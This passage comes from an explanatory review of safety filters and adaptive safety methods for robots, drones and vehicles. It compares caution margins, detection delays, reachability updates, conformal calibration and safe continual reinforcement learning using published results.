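The strongest argument for wide margins is that moderate caution can have little downside. Cherenson and colleagues varied the chance of failure that their filter allowed for the vehicle that cannot stop, and tested each setting from 25 starting positions.

| Accepted chance of failure | Safe runs | Time to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 6.5 s |
| 10% | 80% | 7.4 s |
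| 5% | 88% | 7.5 s |
| 1% | 96% | never reached it |

Going from 50 to 5 percent added one second and prevented most of the failures. Going from 5 to 1 percent prevented two more failures in 25 runs, but the backup ran the whole time and the vehicle circled without arriving. An operator who saw safety improve at each step would have had little warning of this.

Whether stopping is acceptable depends on what the machine is for. A test rig can stand idle for a day, but a robot that stops in a hospital corridor can block stretchers. Cautious assumptions can also create danger. When Svensson and colleagues' planner assumed a slippery road, the vehicle hit an obstacle that it had enough grip to avoid.

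Some caution adds no safety. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* describes a robot in a hallway where an obstacle repeatedly sweeps through, faster than the robot can move. Three filters all kept the robot safe with the same backup, which was to hide in a side pocket. Two of them sent the robot back there whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached its goal. The third, Gatekeeper, also hid the robot the first time, but then found that it could reach the goal before the next pass and let it go. Designers should therefore look for a better check before they accept more risk.

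The effect on learning is harder to remove. A car limited to speeds that are safe at a friction coefficient of 0.15 never has to brake harder than about 1.5 m/s², so ordinary driving never produces evidence that it could safely go faster. It stays slow even on dry asphalt unless it does a deliberate brake test or receives a report from another car.

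## Can a system notice a change and adapt before it does harm?

A car would not have to drive as if every road were icy if it could notice ice and respond in time. That requires

detection time + decision time + recovery time < time until the state is supercritical

Detection ends when the system recognises that something has changed, decision ends when it has chosen a response, and recovery ends when the response takes effect. Braking distance doesn't count as recovery time, because the definition of a supercritical state already allows for it.

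Suppose the car from the earlier example is driving towards the wall at 20 m/s when the dry road turns to packed snow, 160 metres from the wall. It needs 100 metres to stop on snow, so it becomes supercritical after another 60 metres, or 3 seconds. If it takes 1.5 seconds to detect the snow, half a second to decide to brake and half a second to build up braking force, it stops with 10 metres to spare. If the snow begins 60 metres from the wall, the car is supercritical as soon as it reaches the snow. Even instant detection would then be too late, unless the car could recognise the snow from further away.

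Driving more slowly gives the car more time to respond. At 15 m/s, it needs only 56 metres to stop on snow and covers the remaining distance more slowly, so it would have 6.9 seconds instead of 3.

### False alarms and delay

Most detectors compare a measurement with a prediction and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. Measurements are noisy, so a sensitive detector gives many false alarms, and making it less sensitive means it takes longer to detect a real change.

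In an example with invented figures, a detector takes ten independent readings a second, and a change in conditions shifts them by two standard deviations of the noise. The alarm goes off when a single reading exceeds a threshold.

| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 3 standard deviations | 74 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
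| 4 standard deviations | 53 minutes | 4.4 seconds |

The car with 3 seconds to respond could not rely on the last setting, and with the first it would brake for no reason every few seconds. The detector does better if it averages four readings at a time and sets the threshold at four standard deviations of that average. False alarms then come about every three and a half hours, and the delay is about a second. But it takes about 18 seconds to notice a change half as large, which can still be dangerous if the machine was already close to a safety limit.

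### A drone that checks its own model

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues build such a check into a safety filter for a small drone. The filter's model predicts the drone's vertical acceleration from its motor command. The filter treats anything the model leaves out, such as wind, as a disturbance and assumes it stays within a certain range. It then calculates the region from which the drone can avoid the floor and ceiling even under the worst disturbance in that range. The learning controller can take any action inside the region, and the backup policy takes over at the boundary.

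Since the assumed range may be wrong, the drone also measures the disturbance as it flies. It uses these measurements to calculate the probability that the true disturbance at its current state lies within the range. If this probability falls below a threshold, the backup policy takes over, even if the drone is well inside the supposedly safe region. The drone can therefore fly more cautiously without first spending time identifying what has changed.

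The threshold controls the trade-off between false alarms and delay. Suppose the assumed range is −2 to 2 m/s², and the drone's estimate of the disturbance has a standard deviation of 1 m/s². With a threshold of 90 percent, the backup takes over when the estimate reaches about 0.7 m/s². With 80 percent, it takes over at 1.2 m/s², and with 50 percent, at 2.0 m/s², the edge of the range.

False alarms also slow down learning. In one of the group's experiments, a drone began with an untrained controller and immediately fell. The backup stopped it above the floor, then kept interrupting the controller's early attempts to fly. Data from these interruptions contained little information about how the controller's own commands worked. The controller took about 40 seconds to gain control for longer periods.

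To test the check, the researchers switched on a fan about 45 seconds into a flight. The fan stood on the floor and pointed slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the drone descended. Without the check, the drone repeatedly hit the ground. With it, the drone detected the mismatch, backed away and stayed out of the affected area for the rest of the flight.

The drone was a real machine facing a change its model didn't include, which makes this unusually direct evidence. But the conditions helped, because the drone met weak airflow before strong airflow, which gave it time to react, and it could retreat to calm air above. A gust that arrived at full strength just above the floor would have left less time.

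The guarantee is also weaker than the result might suggest, because the drone checked the model only at its current state. A stronger version of the method would check the model over an entire surface enclosing part of the safe region, but existing numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once.

### Recomputing the safe region

Backing away keeps a machine safe for a while, but it needs a new safe region if it is to resume work under the new conditions. A common way to calculate one is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which gives every state x a value V(x). In discrete time steps,

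V(x) = min[ l(x), max over u of V(x′) ]

where l(x) is the present distance from danger and x′ is the state that action u leads to. The value is the closest the system will ever come to danger if it acts as well as possible. States with a value of at least zero form the safe region. Hans and colleagues' formula for the lowest future reward works in much the same way.

The computer has to repeat this calculation over a grid of states until the values settle, and the grid grows rapidly with the number of variables. Fisac and colleagues write that recomputing a region typically takes seconds or minutes. *Updating Safety Online*, a set of lecture slides by Bajcsy, compares three methods for a robot described by its position, speed and heading. The last column shows how far the robot would travel at 1 m/s during the computation.

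| Method | Computing time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Start again from scratch | 51.7 s | 52 m |
| Start from the old values | 12.5 s | 12.5 m |
| Update only the affected states | 0.9 s | 0.9 m |

Updating the safe region from the old values may make it too small, but it will contain no unsafe states as long as the surroundings stay still and the robot correctly perceives everything in its field of view. The fastest method first updates the states that the robot has just found to be free of obstacles, along with their neighbours, and continues outwards until nothing changes.

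In that example the update enlarges the safe region, so a delay restricts the robot more than necessary but doesn't endanger it. When friction falls or a motor weakens, the region shrinks, and a machine that uses the old region during the calculation may enter a state that is no longer safe. An update can also enlarge the region in some places and shrink it in others. In their work on the hospital robot, Kim and colleagues rebuild the safe region at every sensor update and can remove previously safe areas when new obstacles appear.

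An updated safe region can also be dangerous if it relies on too little data, so a machine needs some way to check it. In another of Fisac and colleagues' flights, a drone collected data for 10 seconds, then spent about 2 seconds computing a larger safe region, which was too large. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the assumed range, and the model check kept it away from the floor. After 20 seconds of data, the drone computed a third region, smaller than the second but larger than the original, and resumed its task.

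Some designers do the slow calculation in advance. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) includes the operating conditions as an input to that calculation, so the machine can look up the safe region for new conditions instead of recomputing it. Bajcsy's slides give the example of a rocket landing on a floating pad whose position can change. The lookup is fast, but the machine still has to identify the current conditions, and the designers must have included those conditions in the original calculation.

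Shih, Meier and Rai (2020), in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, avoid the grid altogether. Before deployment, they train a backup policy in simulation on robots with many different masses, inertias and centres of mass. The policy receives these properties as inputs, so it can act differently with a heavy load than with a light one. During operation, the robot repeats the following steps:

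1. Simulate the backup policy from the current state under a range of plausible properties.
2. Allow any action if the simulations stay far enough from danger, and otherwise use the backup.
3. Compare the resulting motion with the prediction and update the estimated properties.

The robot starts with a wide range of possible properties and a small safe region, which can grow as the estimates improve. In simulation, the method reliably kept a three-link arm and a quadrotor with eight state variables away from obstacles, even with added noise that the model left out. A full grid calculation is impractical with more than about five variables. However, the safety check is only as good as the trained backup policy and the range of properties it covers. The method suits an arm that picks up a heavy box, because the box changes the arm's mass. A jammed joint changes which movements are possible,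 and no value for the mass can represent that.

### Calibrating a cruise-control filter

Recorded prediction errors can help set a safety filter's margin. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, do this for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The driving policy stays fixed, and the filter must keep a gap of at least 3 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds, which is 33 metres at 20 m/s.

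The researchers recorded 500 short transitions and used a simple model to predict the car's state 0.1 seconds ahead. They ranked the prediction errors and used the 451st smallest, 0.092, as the margin. If a new transition comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 501 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is at most 0.092 is at least 90 percent. This technique, called conformal calibration, needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

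It requires the new conditions to resemble the old ones. The prediction model assumed that the car in front would keep its speed. When that car braked at 4 m/s², its speed changed by 0.4 m/s in a single step, and the largest errors rose to between 0.40 and 0.41, more than four times the margin.

An adaptive version of the filter recalculates the margin once a second from the last 100 transitions, or 10 seconds of driving. It takes about ten large errors to affect the 90 percent level. Given these settings, the margin should rise one to two seconds after the car in front starts to brake. In the tests, that car braked for only 2 to 2.5 seconds.

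Zhou and colleagues simulated 2,400 drives of up to 50 seconds with each filter. A drive counted as safe if the car always kept the required gap and never crashed.

| Filter | Safe drives |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Standard filter with one model of the car | 74.4% |
| Fixed margin of 0.092 | 88.9% |
| Adaptive margin and choice of models | 94.3% |
| Fixed margin of 0.45 | 95.3% |
| Standard filter with eight models of the car | 99.0% |

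No filtered car crashed, whereas the unfiltered cars crashed 904 times. The adaptive filter clearly beat the standard filter with one model, but a larger fixed margin did slightly better. In a separate test, a fixed margin tuned on other drives kept 162 of 180 drives safe, compared with 158 for the adaptive filter, a difference too small to favour either. The tests therefore did not show that online adaptation is safer than a well-chosen fixed margin.

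The filter with eight models did best, but those models covered every combination of mass, slope and actuator strength in the main test. Its result shows the benefit of anticipating the right conditions, and it might do worse with cars outside that set. The adaptive filter needed about a fifth less computing time.

### Why a changed filter needs fresh calibration

The 90 percent guarantee covers one step, and a drive has up to 500. In one set of tests, the error stayed within the margin on 97 percent of separately sampled steps. At that rate, a 500-step drive would contain about 15 errors outside the margin on average. In each of the 120 full-length drives in those tests, the error exceeded the margin at least once.

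It is difficult to base the margin instead on recordings of whole drives, using the largest error in each, because the filter influences which errors occur. Suppose engineers calibrate a filter that brakes late, and the results lead them to use a larger margin. The car now brakes earlier, keeps longer gaps and spends more time at different speeds. The model may be more or less accurate in these conditions, so the old recordings no longer represent the drives that the new filter will produce.

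To restore the guarantee, the engineers have to keep the new filter fixed, record new drives with it and check that its margin covers the largest errors. If they change the margin again, they need another set of drives or a proof that the change has only a limited effect. A filter that adjusts itself every second never stays fixed long enough to be checked this way, so Zhou and colleagues do not claim the guarantee for their adaptive version.

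The guarantee also requires the car to have a safe action available. In a 90,000-step test of a version designed to match the theory more closely, the filter fell back on maximum braking on 1,224 steps. On 812 of those steps, no action satisfied all the filter's constraints.

### Relearning after a change

The cruise-control policy didn't learn during its drives. A policy that does learn may take a long time to recover from a change and may forget how to handle the old conditions. Coursey and colleagues tested this with the two-legged runner and the robot arm from the first section, and with a four-legged "ant". The ant had to stay below about 2.6 m/s while the researchers removed and restored its two front or two back legs.

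They compared eight methods. PPO is an ordinary learning algorithm that pursues reward alone. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID also try to limit harm. Two methods try to preserve old skills: experience replay mixes old data into new training, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to parts of the neural network that mattered for earlier tasks. Its penalty is

(λ/2) × Σ F_i × (θ_i − θ_i*)²

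where θ_i is a network weight, θ_i* is its value after the earlier task, F_i measures its importance there, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The group's two methods build on EWC. Safe EWC subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged but gives less protection to weights associated with behaviour that has a high safety cost, so that the network can forget it.

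In the table, cost measures violations of the speed limit. Forgetting is the drop in reward when a robot returns to an earlier task, as a fraction of the reward it gained by learning that task. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Runner: cost | Runner: forgetting | Ant: cost | Ant: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 0.242 | 9,181 | 0.022 |
| CPO | 496 | 0.588 | 886 | 0.303 |
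| PPO-Lag | 831 | 0.284 | 1,010 | 0.001 |
| CPPO-PID | 577 | 0.242 | 801 | 0.013 |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 0.242 | 11,062 | 0.008 |
| Experience replay | 667 | 0.173 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 0.180 | 312 | 0.051 |
| CF-EWC | 6,294 | 0.221 | 11,209 | 0.006 |

Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both robots, but its lead over CPO on the runner is uncertain because its cost varied widely between runs (standard deviation 452). Experience replay looks good on the runner only because the robot barely learned to run, so it rarely broke the speed limit. Most methods forgot little on the ant because they were still improving when they returned to a task.

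CF-EWC's high costs show that a network doesn't learn safe behaviour just by forgetting unsafe behaviour. Coursey and colleagues also tried moving Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to the loss that training minimises. The results matched those of PPO with EWC to the last reported digit, so the penalty apparently had no effect there.

The arm was harder. Its cost depended on how far it tipped the coffee mug, and forgetting here refers to its success rate.

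| Method | Tasks completed | Cost | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 112,210 | 0.440 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 | 0.560 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 55,758 | 0.025 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | 18,057 | −0.618 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 130,253 | 0.366 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 | 0.070 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 126,259 | 0.510 |

The three methods with the lowest costs rarely completed the task. CPO combined low cost and task completion better than the others, but its violations spiked when the task changed, as the first section showed. A method can therefore have an acceptable average cost and still be dangerous just after a change, when the timing condition matters most.

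These experiments do not test the first part of that condition, because the researchers assumed that agents know when a task changes. They also defined safety as keeping a cost low on average, and gave the agents a million or more time steps per task. This setup is reasonable for studying forgetting, but a car on ice does not have a million steps in which to adapt.

### Comparing the speed of change with the speed of recovery

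Tomashevskiy's method in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, from July 2026, tries to judge in advance whether an agent can adapt in time. A neural network summarises recent experience as a list of numbers that represents current conditions, and another network forecasts this list ten updates ahead. The method then calculates

ρ = predicted change / recovery capacity

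The predicted change is the distance between the current list and the forecast. Recovery capacity is a cautious estimate, based on earlier training, of the largest change from which the agent has returned to a low rate of violations soon enough. If the predicted change is 0.6 and the capacity is 0.4, their ratio, ρ, is 1.5. Whenever ρ exceeds 1, the method allows only actions with a lower predicted risk, and it can also penalise risky actions during training.

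The test was a simulated motorway merge in which traffic density, speed, aggressiveness and sensor noise changed. The table gives average violation rates over ten random seeds. "Early" covers the first 1,000 steps after each change, "late" covers steps 3,000 to 5,000, and "peak" is the worst 1,000-step stretch.

| Version | Early | Peak | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 0.069 | 0.084 | 0.070 |
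| Training penalty only | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.060 |
| Action filter only | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| Both | 0.044 | 0.054 | 0.040 |

The full method cut the early violation rate by 36 percent, from 0.069 to 0.044. The filter alone did better on the other two measures, and its confidence interval for early violations overlaps with the full method's. Most of the benefit may therefore come from filtering actions.

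The early rate, however, doesn't measure recovery from a change. Conditions had a 50 percent chance of switching at each step, so they lasted two steps on average and switched about 500 times in a 1,000-step window. The paper acknowledges that other switches can occur within a window, but the early and late windows overlap so much that they measure nearly the same thing. Without a safety method, the early and late rates were almost identical. The paper also tested slower switching, but even the slowest setting had about ten switches per 1,000 steps.

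Such rapid switching is also a poor test of forecasting. If the forecast looks ten steps ahead and conditions switch at random every two steps, the current conditions are almost useless for predicting later ones. A better test would change conditions once, keep them fixed afterward and record how long the agent took to become safe again.

The method's theory has a different weakness. It bounds the probability of a violation by

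α + L × δ

where α is the probability before the change, δ is the size of the change and L is a Lipschitz bound on how quickly risk can grow. Near a threshold, a small change can greatly increase the risk. On the earlier bend, a car at 20 m/s holds its lane when the friction coefficient is 0.52 but eventually runs wide at 0.50. For the risk to rise from near 0 to near 1 over that interval, L has to be about 50. The bound for a harmless drop from 0.80 to 0.52 is then about 14, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A smaller L, estimated from mild changes, would make the bound wrong at the threshold.

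Recovery capacity has the same problem, because it assumes that changes of similar size are similarly hard to recover from. An agent that has recovered from many drops in friction on straight roads may overestimate its ability to handle an equally large drop on a curve.

### When there may be no safe action left

In a companion paper from May 2026, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy assumes a response is available. The method gives each trip a budget for safety costs. At every step, a filter divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and blocks actions whose safety cost exceeds this share. It reduces the share further in dense or rapidly changing traffic. Across four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate fell from 0.0822 to 0.0069.

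The paper proves that every action the car takes stays within the limit, but it assumes that an action within the limit always exists. Given that assumption, the proof is almost immediate, because the filter picks such an action. The proof therefore gives no guarantee in supercritical states, which are the most dangerous.

The assumption also conflicts with how the budget should work. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, each step's share is 0.1. The share for the remaining steps can shrink only if an action uses more than its share, which the assumption rules out. The budget therefore makes the car more cautious only after the guarantee has failed. The low collision rate suggests that a good enough action was usually available in these simulations.

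The related May paper *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* lists the lack of a feasible fallback as a way its method can fail, along with abrupt changes that its forecasts don't cover. In its merging test, fixed constraints cut the average number of violations from 165.1 to 4.8, and adaptive ones cut it to 1.6. The adaptive version's detector read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, an advantage a real car would not have.

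### Which kinds of change have researchers tested?

| Work | What changed or was unknown | How the system found out | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | Airflow from a fan | Compared its motion with a model | Real drone |
| Shih and colleagues | Mass, inertia and centre of mass | Estimated them from its motion | Simulation |
| Zhou and colleagues | Car mass, slope and actuator strength; braking by the car in front | Compared the car's exact state with predictions | Simulation |
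| Coursey and colleagues | Missing legs or a new task | Assumed to know | Simulation |
| *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* | Traffic and sensor noise | Inferred them from recent experience | Simulation |

None of these tests let a condition drift slowly until the backup policy stopped working, as in the gas turbine. Coursey and colleagues chose abrupt changes. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the car's mass and actuator strength stayed the same throughout each drive, and only the car in front changed its behaviour.

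The component failures tested also left the systems largely able to stay safe. The weakest actuator in the cruise-control tests still provided three quarters of the normal maximum braking force. Losing a leg made it harder for the runner and the ant to earn rewards, but they could still obey the speed limit by slowing down. A brake failure is more dangerous because it removes the action the car needs to stay safe.

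The tests did not cover rule changes, such as a newly closed lane, or sensors that give plausible but false readings. A model check like the drone's could miss a lane closure or a new speed limit, and false readings can corrupt the measurements it relies on.
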